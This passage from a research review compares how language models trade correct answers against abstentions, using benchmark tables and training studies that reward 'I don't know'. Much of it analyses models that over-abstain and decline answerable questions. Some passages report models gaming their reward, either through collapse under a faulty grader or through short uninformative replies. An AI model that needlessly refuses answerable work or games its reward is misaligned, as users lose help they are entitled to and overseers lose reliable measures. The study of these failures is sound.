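The September 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and most of the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Both give accuracy and hallucination rates for some models, and the table includes the shares of wrong answers and abstentions calculated from these rates. Because of rounding, these shares can be off by about a percentage point, and the calculated hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 can be off by several. "Declined" includes a small number of partly correct answers.

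| Model | Tested | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning (OpenAI) | Nov 2025, v1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Nov 2025, v1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | Nov 2025, v1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Sep 2026, v1 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51 | 43 |
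| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Sep 2026, v1 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Oct 2026, v1.1 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Oct 2026, v1.1 | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Oct 2026, v1.1 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Late 2026, v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 67 |

The best models of late 2026 can answer far more of the questions correctly than those of a year earlier, and they differ widely in how often they abstain. Google's Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer about half of the questions in October, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score, declined about a tenth.

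Fable's hallucination rate of 57%, compared with Argon's 4%, doesn't show that Fable guesses too much, because the rate counts reasonable attempts that turn out wrong as well as reckless guesses. Suppose Fable had an 87% chance of being right on each of 91 questions out of 100 and less than an even chance on the other nine. At λ = 1, it should answer the 91 and decline the nine. It would then get about 79 right and 12 wrong, which matches its actual figures, even though it made the right decision on every question. At λ = 9, it should decline the 91 questions too.

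### Ranking well by answering less

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's share of right answers was 13 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers about 11 points lower, and these differences nearly cancel when the penalty for a wrong answer (λ) is 1. Argon would be ahead if the penalty were above about 1.1.

In a more extreme case from the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, outranked GPT-5 with less than half as many right answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for an error. Under that rule, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5. Jackson and colleagues also point out that Haiku's high abstention rate may still be useful in a product that passes declined questions to a search tool, because an abstention then causes the user little more than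 a short delay.

A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth of the 36 models in that first round, since only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no model came close to doing so. The highest abstention rate was 58%, and the next highest was 35%. Models now know more, so a score of zero would be far behind the leading models.

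Argon's benchmark scores suggest that it abstained too much, but they don't prove it. On the September question set it got 50% right, five points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model that scored far lower on the company's broader index of abilities. The older model must therefore have correctly answered some questions, at least 5% of the set, that Argon declined or got wrong, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. On the October set, Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out a month after Argon, gave 10 points more right answers than Argon and about 2.5 points more wrong ones. If Carbon knew only what Argon knew and simply attempted more questions, about 80% of the extra attempts succeeded, and Argon lost points by abstaining whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was below about four times the reward for a right one. But Carbon may well know more. Only forcing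 Argon to answer the questions it declined would settle this, and the benchmark does not do that.

Argon's figures show how much the hallucination rate depends on the questions. The rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions of the benchmark, while accuracy barely changed. Some of the drop may have come from correcting faulty questions that led the old version to wrongly mark answers as errors. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%.

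Ranking models by hallucination rate alone favours abstention even more than the main score does, because a model that declines every question gets 0%. Carbon (medium reasoning) and Argon have the lowest rates on the current version, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%. Carbon's rate with high reasoning was 11%, but without its accuracy at both settings, one can't tell whether the extra attempts were worthwhile.

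The hallucination rate also counts towards a better-known ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that always abstains earns five of these 15 points, as does a model that answers every question and gets half of them right. These two models also tie when the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

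For models at the top of the table, this weighting can penalise a right answer. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets 79 right and 12 wrong and declines 9, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, although it has made no new mistake. The higher accuracy adds 0.1 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate removes about 0.14, so the index falls slightly. On the same weighting, Fable and Carbon score roughly ten points each, although Fable leads by 13 points on correct minus wrong.

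### Evidence that models abstain too little

Most of the published evidence from 2025 concerns models that answer when they should abstain. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, 33 of the 36 models scored zero or below, so they would have done at least as well by abstaining on every question.

*AbstentionBench*, from June 2025, tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer outright, drawn from 20 datasets. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, including in maths and science, which such training focuses on. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction raised abstention but did not fix the underlying problem. These findings cover only recall, meaning how often models abstain on questions with no good answer, so the models may still abstain needlessly on other questions. For example, a model could invent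 a solution to an impossible maths problem and then decline a factual question that it would have got right.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) traces a similar loss to reinforcement learning. Song, Shi and Zhao built a set of maths problems that were unsolvable because necessary information was missing or ambiguous, and measured how often models declined to answer them before and after training. Standard reinforcement finetuning could cut that rate by more than 80%, probably because ordinary training problems all have solutions, so models are never rewarded for recognising an unsolvable one. When unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training data, models regained much of the lost abstention, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

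Before training models with a reward for abstention, Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether telling a model the penalty for wrong answers would be enough. They gave 11 leading models questions from GSM8K (school maths), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They told each model that it could answer "I don't know", that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and that it should maximise its expected score. In a control condition, they mentioned no penalty.

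Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 barely changed how often the models abstained or answered wrongly. They typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question at a penalty of 25 and −9.1 at 100, whereas abstaining every time would score zero. Reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the rest, and in some cases accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

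These flat results could mean that the models did not take the penalty into account, or that they treated almost every answer as more than 99% certain, in which case answering is the right response even at a penalty of 100. Mohamadi and colleagues favour the first explanation, and report that some models expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but answered anyway. The second would also be a serious fault, because the models are wrong more than a tenth of the time. Under either explanation, the models abstained too little for the scoring rule they were given.

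Instructions can greatly change how often models abstain in other settings. GPT-5-mini abstained often, but almost stopped doing so on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess if unsure. It may be harder to get a model that rarely abstains to do so more often, and by an amount that fits a stated penalty.

The newer models no longer behave alike on AA-Omniscience. Hallucination rates fell most among Google's models, from 91% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. OpenAI's fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Anthropic's larger models stayed near one half, at 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but their accuracy rose from 36% to about 65%, so the share of all questions they got wrong fell from 31% to 17%. These comparisons span different question sets and model sizes. AA-Omniscience also never varies a stated penalty,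 as the test by Mohamadi and colleagues did. Gemini 4's results show that a leading model can abstain on a large share of hard questions and still score well, but they don't show whether it would answer more if told that the penalty for errors was small.

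## What happens when training penalises wrong answers or rewards abstention?

Most models trained with these penalties or rewards give fewer wrong answers, and many also give fewer right ones. Losing right answers is not always a fault. One check is to take the answers the model no longer gives and compare the share that were right with the answering threshold, which is the lowest chance of being right at which a question is worth attempting. If 30 of 70 such answers were right (about 43%), declining all 70 questions is better than attempting them when the threshold is 50%, but worse when it is 25%.

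This check is rough because it assumes that training changed only which questions the model attempts, and it treats the dropped questions as a single group, although the model may have been able to identify some that it could answer. But it needs only figures that researchers usually publish, and its result sometimes contradicts their conclusions.

### Supervised training on "I don't know" examples

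The supervised methods of 2023 and 2024 now serve mostly as baselines for reinforcement learning. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each training question once and sorted the questions by whether the answer was right. In the main version, the training text gave the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, so the model still learned to answer everything. A variant replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later comparisons use labels of that kind. The paper reported higher accuracy on the questions its models were willing to answer, but that measure cannot reveal over-abstention.

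A label based on a single answer is noisy, because a question that the model gets right half the time could get either label. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model. They counted a question as known only if all ten were right, and labelled the rest "I don't know". This rule is very strict, since a question that the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of counting as known. The chance reaches one half when the model is right 93% of the time, which corresponds to an error penalty λ of about 14.

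Supervised fine-tuning made the model decline questions it knew the answers to. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem with preference training, in which the model learns from ranked pairs of responses. They ranked a right answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Unlike supervised examples, which only give the model responses to imitate, these pairs also show when abstaining is the worse choice.

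Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that training on such labels cut accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on NaturalQuestions. They attribute the drop to two problems. Questions that look nearly identical in the model's internal representation often receive opposite labels, and a model that can't separate them may decline to answer both. The labels also reflect what the model knew before training, and its knowledge changes as it trains.

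To test the second reason, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only the questions it already answered most reliably. Among multiple-choice exam questions where the model had originally given the right answer a probability below one half, that probability rose on 69%. Some of these rises may have been tiny, so 69% is not the share of "I don't know" labels that had become wrong. Their remedy, CRaFT, does a similar round of fine-tuning first and removes questions from the "I don't know" set if the model improves on them.

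Abstention can also spread to subjects outside the training data. Wei and colleagues trained their R-Tuning baseline on factual questions and tested it on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Before this training, the model got 83.0% right and declined 0.7%, but afterwards it got 2.4% right and declined 91.3%.

The "I don't know" labels explain only part of this loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on the factual questions without those labels also cut GSM8K accuracy to 16.3%, and that model answered all the other problems incorrectly. Both models had probably learned to give short answers without working through the problem. A third version, trained on the model's own written reasoning, including some that ended in "I don't know", still got 79.5% right and declined only 0.9%.

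R-Tuning produced about 14 points fewer right answers and 77 points fewer wrong ones than ordinary fine-tuning. Declining to answer was therefore sensible at λ = 1 for a model that had lost most of its arithmetic ability. The model could have answered most of these problems before fine-tuning, so the main fault was that fine-tuning damaged that ability.

### TruthRL and the price of an abstention

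Wei and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as the alternative. Their method, TruthRL, uses GRPO with the +1, 0, −1 reward. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages, and used a larger language model to grade the answers. They also tried a binary reward and two other values for the abstention reward. The table gives CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages, along with each reward's equivalent error penalty and threshold.

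| Abstention reward | λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Same as a wrong answer (binary) | 0 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

None of these runs collapsed, and all of them ended with more right answers than the untrained model. Switching from the binary reward to the neutral abstention reward reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. About 16% of the dropped answers were right, far below the 50% threshold.

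Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 also removed mostly wrong answers, with only 13% of the removed answers being right. Since the threshold at −0.5 is 25%, the model trained with that reward was still guessing too much. When the reward rose from 0 to +0.5, however, 63% of the removed answers were right. Wei and colleagues describe this as excessive abstention, which is true at λ = 1, the penalty they use to score every model. But the +0.5 reward sets a threshold of 75%, so a model does better under that reward by dropping answers like these. At λ = 3, the model trained with +0.5 scores about 3 points per 100 questions, while the model trained with a reward of 0 loses between 1 and 2.

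Removing the web pages raised abstention, as expected when a model has less information. Without them, and with the neutral reward, Llama-3.1-8B declined 45% of CRAG questions. Qwen2.5-7B declined 66% of CRAG questions and 91% of MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. It answered 3.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and 5.3% incorrectly, so at λ = 1 it would have scored slightly better by declining them all.

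Training seems to have worked better when the model learned from newly sampled answers. Preference training on a fixed set of the model's own answers scored 6.8 points per 100 CRAG questions at λ = 1. Rebuilding that set after each round raised the score to 28.0 by the third round, though it fell to 19.0 in the fourth. TruthRL, which samples new answers throughout, reached 37.2. When Wei and colleagues added their fixed "I don't know" labels to the ternary reward, the score fell to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model changed, which is also the second of Zhu and colleagues' explanations.

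The same reward did lead to collapse when a simple rule replaced the language model as grader. The trained model then got 3.6% of questions wrong and almost none right, so it must have declined about 96%. The rule probably marked many right answers as wrong, so abstaining earned the most reward. For one CRAG question, the reference answer is a full sentence saying that the singer Lizzo has never won a certain Grammy, and the model's answer is 0. The language-model grader accepted this answer, but a comparison of the two texts would not.

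### Small changes in reward, large changes in abstention

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining when training two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% of questions right and Qwen 67.5%. In every run, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. Each cell lists the percentages right, wrong and declined after training.

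| Abstention reward | λ | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 1.9 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Granite's abstention jumps from 7% to 78% as the threshold rises from 37.5% to 50%, passing its starting accuracy of about 47%. A model that can't tell which questions it knows should switch from answering everything to declining everything when the threshold passes its accuracy. Granite could evidently tell to some extent, since it got 15 of its last 21 answers right. Qwen's starting accuracy is above all four thresholds, and its abstention rises more gradually.

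Granite lost about two thirds of its right answers between the second and third rows, but 44% of the dropped answers were right, which is below the new threshold, so the reward favoured most of this loss. In the last row, Granite declined everything and earned zero, while the model from the row above would have earned about 4 points per 100 questions under the same rule. By that measure, Granite over-abstained. But the test set had only about 100 questions, and two more errors among the 21 answers from the row above would have erased the difference.

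Qwen's third row looks more like needless abstention. When Jha and colleagues gave the untrained model the fifth option, it got 65.4% right, got 27.3% wrong and declined 7.3%. Training with a neutral abstention reward lowered its share of right answers by almost ten percentage points and barely reduced its share of wrong ones. Some of the drop may be lost ability, since the Qwen model that never abstained also became less accurate, and some may be chance.

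### When a model never tries abstaining

On MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, Granite declined only 0.03% of the time before training when allowed to. Jha and colleagues trained it on about 8,000 questions, sampling eight answers to each. At that rate, one pass through the data would contain roughly 20 abstentions among 64,000 answers, so training would have very few to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the model's accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but it never declined, so the remaining 34% of its answers were wrong.

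To get the model to try abstaining, Jha and colleagues first gave it a warm-up, fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They count this as a success because the untrained model got 54% wrong. But compared with the model trained without the warm-up, it gave 31 percentage points fewer right answers and only 8 points fewer wrong ones, so about 79% of the answers it gave up would have been right. Under this reward, declining scores better than answering only when the answer has less than a 25% chance of being right.

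They also tried choosing the "I don't know" examples by R-Tuning's method, labelling the questions the model had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with the −0.25 reward, this model got 8.6% right and 10.1% wrong and declined 81.2%, which gives it 2.5 points per 100 questions. The model trained with the same reward but no warm-up scored 45.6, so the reward can't explain the gap. The warmed-up model was also less accurate on the problems it attempted, so the warm-up seems to have made it worse at solving problems as well as less willing to answer.

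Jha and colleagues think the cause was that "I don't know" made up about 60% of responses after this warm-up. That explanation fits their maths results but not their medical ones. On MedMCQA, abstention after the R-Tuning warm-up was between 4% and 8% at every reward they tried, including the neutral reward, which led to 78% abstention without a warm-up.

### Raising the penalty from 0 to 20

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the abstention reward at zero and raised the penalty for errors, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, using a variant of GRPO with no KL anchor. The copy trained without a penalty solved about 84% of the test puzzles and got nearly all the others wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, the model solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%, so only about a third of the answers it withheld would have been right. It declined about 10% of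 the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

At λ = 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training and fell back to 10% by step 300. The model declined more than 95% of the hard puzzles throughout. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery on easy puzzles as evidence that the model was learning when to abstain and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles.

Overlong responses may have contributed to the λ = 20 copy declining every puzzle. A response that broke the required format or exceeded 4,096 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) lost half as many points as a wrong answer. At the start, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles and 25% of responses to easy ones exceeded the limit. At λ = 20, each of these lost 10 points, while a short "I don't know" lost none.

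The λ = 10 copy also declined some puzzles that it should have attempted. Mohamadi and colleagues picked out five that it was especially likely to decline. The penalty-free copy solved three of these at least 98% of the time, well above the 91% threshold, but the λ = 10 copy declined them in 69% to 78% of attempts. The penalty-free copy solved the other two about 86% to 88% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the λ = 10 copy's reward favoured declining them, and it always did.

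An "I don't know" in these experiments often means that one line of reasoning failed. Of 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% referred to time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". When the λ = 1 copy retried the puzzles it had declined, with up to 64 attempts at each in all, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of these extra answers were right. The model answered only once it had found a line of reasoning it would commit to, so this doesn't mean it should have guessed the first time.

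The trade-off was milder when Mohamadi and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on the harder MATH problems. The last column of the table shows what share of the answers dropped since the row above were right.

| λ | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right among newly dropped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 14% |
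| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 88% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one point. Beyond that, most of the answers the model dropped were right. The model trained at λ = 2 was slightly too cautious, since the λ = 1 model would have scored a little higher under the λ = 2 rule. At λ = 10, the model gave up between seven and eight right answers for each error it avoided, which still raises the score when an error loses ten points. These figures come from each run's best-scoring checkpoint, so they would not show a temporary spike like the one on the puzzles.

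Mohamadi and colleagues also checked how the penalty-free model did on the problems that each of the other models usually declined. Its average accuracy was 34% on those declined at λ = 1 and 75% on those declined at λ = 10, below the threshold in both cases. Declining each set was therefore better than having the penalty-free model answer all of it. But a set with an average of 75% can include many problems that the model would almost always have solved.

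Near-total abstention in the medical results came from a penalty that was too high for what the model could do, whereas on the puzzles at λ = 20, training missed a policy that would have earned more. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, where it got about half the questions right without a penalty. At λ = 5, it attempted only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. At λ = 10, it declined 99.6%. The λ = 5 model would have lost about 3 points per 100 questions under the λ = 10 rule, so declining nearly everything was better than any other policy these runs had produced.

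### Stating the penalty during training

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which requires one model that adapts to it. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model on MATH. For each problem, they drew the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and included it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with a 34-point difference among the separately trained models.

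A model can ignore the stated penalty and still earn a fair reward by acting as though every error carried the average penalty of 3.6. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model with the penalty fixed at 3.6, and it did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties, which had apparently learned little beyond this simpler policy. The result covers one model and one way of mixing the penalties, so it does not rule out better methods.

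### Rewarding "I don't know" as much as a right answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that seems to encourage a model to abstain on every question. A second model compares each response with documents retrieved from the web. The response earns 1 if the documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" makes no factual claim, so it earns as much as a right answer. The threshold formula then gives (1 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 100%. Answering can never earn more than abstaining, and it earns less on average whenever there is any chance of error.

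The trained Qwen3-8B still answered some questions, although a model that maximised this reward would have stopped answering. It declined 27.5% of the questions in GPQA and 55.2% of those in PopQA, which covers both well-known and lesser-known subjects. Its share of right answers fell by less than 15% in relative terms on both sets. On PopQA, right answers fell from about 20% of questions to 18%, and wrong answers fell from about 71% to 27%.

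Chen and colleagues also ran the forced-answer test, which most of the other studies lack. When the model had to give its best guess, it got 20.6% of PopQA and 48.8% of GPQA right, slightly more than before training, so it had kept its knowledge. Assuming it did equally well in both tests on the questions it had chosen to answer, it got only about 5% of the declined PopQA questions and about 17% of the declined GPQA questions right when forced. Blind guessing among GPQA's four options would get 25%. Abstaining on these questions would make sense even if the penalty for a wrong answer were well below 1.

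The model kept answering partly because training compares the answers within a group. If all the sampled answers to a question are right or abstentions, they all earn 1 and training favours none of them. Training favours abstaining only where some of the samples are wrong, so abstention grows mainly on questions the model gets wrong. The KL anchor limits changes to the rest of the model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of their general ability tests fell by more than 10%.

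These safeguards mattered because the reward itself never favours answering, so longer training or a weaker KL penalty could have led to far more abstention. Chen and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for a 4B model. In a separate comparison, the lower coefficient let the model raise its reward by writing very short, uninformative responses. The training prompts were ordinary user requests, many of which call for long responses, so the abstentions on short factual questions were a side effect.

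### Which runs collapsed?

The table compares the main runs. "Right without it" is accuracy before training, except for Mohamadi and colleagues' models, where it is accuracy after training at λ = 0. All figures except λ are percentages, and some are approximate.

| Training | Questions | λ | Right without it | Right after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, R-Tuning | GSM8K | – | 83 | 2 | 91 |
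| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG with web pages | 1 | 49 | 57 | 24 |
| Same, rule-based grader | CRAG with web pages | 1 | 49 | 0 | 96 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B | MedMCQA | 1 | 45 | 15 | 78 |
| Same | MedMCQA | 1.9 | 45 | 0 | 100 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B | MedMCQA | 1.9 | 65 | 48 | 41 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B | MATH | 0.6 | 46 | 66 | 0 |
| Same, after R-Tuning warm-up | MATH | 0.6 | 46 | 9 | 81 |
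| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | 10 | 84 | 66 | 33 |
| Same | Logic puzzles | 20 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | MATH, harder problems | 10 | 88 | 63 | 34 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | MedMCQA | 2 | 50 | 16 | 79 |
| Same | MedMCQA | 10 | 50 | under 1 | over 99 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | PopQA | no finite value | 20 | 18 | 55 |

The effect of a given penalty depends on how reliable the model's best answers are. At λ = 10, models declined about a third of the puzzles and maths problems but nearly all of the medical questions. The model's best answers were right more than 99% of the time on the puzzles but less than 91% of the time on the medical questions.

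Starting accuracy matters less than the model's ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, which started at 47% on CRAG, about the same as Granite on MedMCQA. With the same +1, 0, −1 reward, it declined about 30% of the questions, while Granite declined 78%. A likely reason is that CRAG's web pages help a model see whether it has the answer, whereas an exam question gives few such clues. But models also differ on the same benchmark. Qwen3-1.7B had similar accuracy to Granite on MedMCQA and declined only 46% at λ = 1. At λ = 2, it still answered correctly often enough to score above zero, which makes it more likely that Granite's total abstention at λ = 1.9 was a failure of learning.

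Retrieval reduces abstention, but models can avoid collapse without it, as both of Wei and colleagues' main models did on CRAG. Two other changes, the rule-based grader and the R-Tuning warm-up on MATH, led to near-total or very high abstention with the same reward. Likewise, Gao and colleagues' model collapsed under the +1, 0, −1 reward in only one configuration.

It is harder to judge whether a KL anchor prevents collapse. Wei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used one, and their models mostly avoided collapse, while the puzzle models had none and one of them collapsed. But the λ = 10 puzzle model recovered without an anchor, and Wei and colleagues' model collapsed under the rule-based grader even though their standard settings include one. None of these experiments repeats a collapsed run with only the anchor changed.

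## Why can training end in silence when answering would earn more?

Training changes a model in small steps, each based on a few sampled answers, so it can settle on a policy that scores worse than others the model could have learned. That seems to have happened to the puzzle model trained at λ = 20, which declined every puzzle even though the λ = 10 model would have scored well under the λ = 20 rule. The drift towards abstaining begins with how GRPO compares several answers to one question.

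### How a group of answers favours abstaining

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, and a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows the advantages for two possible groups of eight responses. In the first, the average score is −0.625 and the spread (standard deviation) is 0.48. In the second, the average is −0.375 and the spread is 0.70.

| Group | Response | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
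|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong, 3 abstaining | Wrong | −1 | −0.375 | −0.77 |
| | Abstaining | 0 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 1 right, 4 wrong, 3 abstaining | Right | 1 | +1.375 | +1.98 |
| | Wrong | −1 | −0.625 | −0.90 |
| | Abstaining | 0 | +0.375 | +0.54 |

Abstaining becomes more likely in both cases, even though the second group contains a right answer. That answer has the largest advantage, so training makes it more likely relative to the wrong ones. But the advantages in a group add to zero, and the three abstentions total +1.62, so the five attempts total −1.62. On balance, the model learns to attempt this question less often.

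The average score in such a group is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight. An abstention scores zero, so it is above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. With four right answers, one wrong answer and three abstentions, each abstention's advantage would be −0.54. If a wrong answer scores −λ instead of −1, an abstention is above average when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones.

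This push usually favours whichever choice has the higher expected reward. Chen and Li (2026) show in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that, when training subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the spread, giving no answer has a positive expected advantage exactly when the model's chance of answering correctly is below the answering threshold. The arithmetic of one group therefore doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions it usually gets right.

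### When abstaining spreads faster than skill

Practice can raise a model's chance of being right, so a model may learn to decline a question it would soon have been able to answer.

Gao and colleagues looked for this problem in a pilot study. They sampled eight responses to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using NaturalQuestions and a trivia set, and sorted each group of eight by whether it contained right answers, wrong answers or abstentions. They set aside groups with only one kind of response, where every advantage is zero, and groups with only right and wrong answers, which don't directly teach the model when to abstain. Most of the remaining groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer.

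Such groups are common on hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, answers it wrongly 60% of the time and abstains the other 30%, about 41% of its groups of eight will mix errors with abstentions and contain no right answer. These groups give the model no training signal under a binary reward, but a ternary reward always pushes it towards abstaining. Gao and colleagues call the result an "abstention trap", in which the model stops attempting questions before it has explored what it can answer.

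The number of these groups doesn't by itself prove a fault in the reward. Before training, Llama was correct on about 41% of the NaturalQuestions questions it attempted, so declining many of them was the right choice at λ = 1. There is stronger evidence in the same model's result after training with a binary reward, when it got 56.3% of all the questions right. At that accuracy, attempting every question would have earned more than abstaining on every question, but a model that had stopped answering early in training could not have improved that far.

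How far the ternary-trained model moved towards abstention depended on the batch size, the number of examples behind each update. Accuracy fell early in training at all three sizes that Gao and colleagues tried, and at the smallest, 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention. Smaller batches give noisier updates, which may be enough to push a model into always abstaining. It can't recover from this, because when every response is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

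The ternary runs in the main results kept answering, though Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.0% of the questions in NaturalQuestions. Compared with the untrained model, its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9% and its wrong ones from 44.5% to 5.1%. Only about 22% of the answers it stopped giving had been right, so at λ = 1 abstaining this often was better than answering as the untrained model did.

Chen and Li use a simple mathematical model of how often a learner attempts problems and how often its attempts succeed. While its success rate is below the threshold, the learner attempts problems less and less often, which slows its improvement. In one example, λ = 1, the success rate starts at 20%, and skill responds to training half as strongly as the decision to attempt does. A learner that starts by attempting half the problems recovers and ends up solving all of them. One that starts by attempting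 a quarter eventually stops attempting any, with its success rate stuck at about 31%. The starting attempt rate that separates these two outcomes is 36%.

With no penalty, this learner always ends up answering everything correctly, because its skill is assumed to reach 100% with enough practice. That assumption is more plausible for mathematics than for obscure facts, which a language model can't work out by trying harder.

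Chen and Li also trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response, where failing to answer usually meant running out of tokens. Before training, the model submitted answers to 39.2% of the test problems. Training with a penalty of 1 left that almost unchanged, at 39.6%, while training with a binary reward raised it to 60.3%. Chen and Li then withheld the binary-trained model's least certain answers, which left it with 33.9% of all problems right and 7.1% wrong. The penalty-trained model got 29.4% right and 10.2% wrong, so it scored about 8 points less per 100 problems under the rule it was trained on.

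Bottman and Oblomkov varied the penalty for wrong answers on school maths problems. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got 70% of its attempts right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of about 2.3. At a penalty of roughly 2.9, the model kept answering, although its starting accuracy was below the 75% needed to break even. At roughly 9.4, the model was answering at most 3% of the test problems by the end of both runs.

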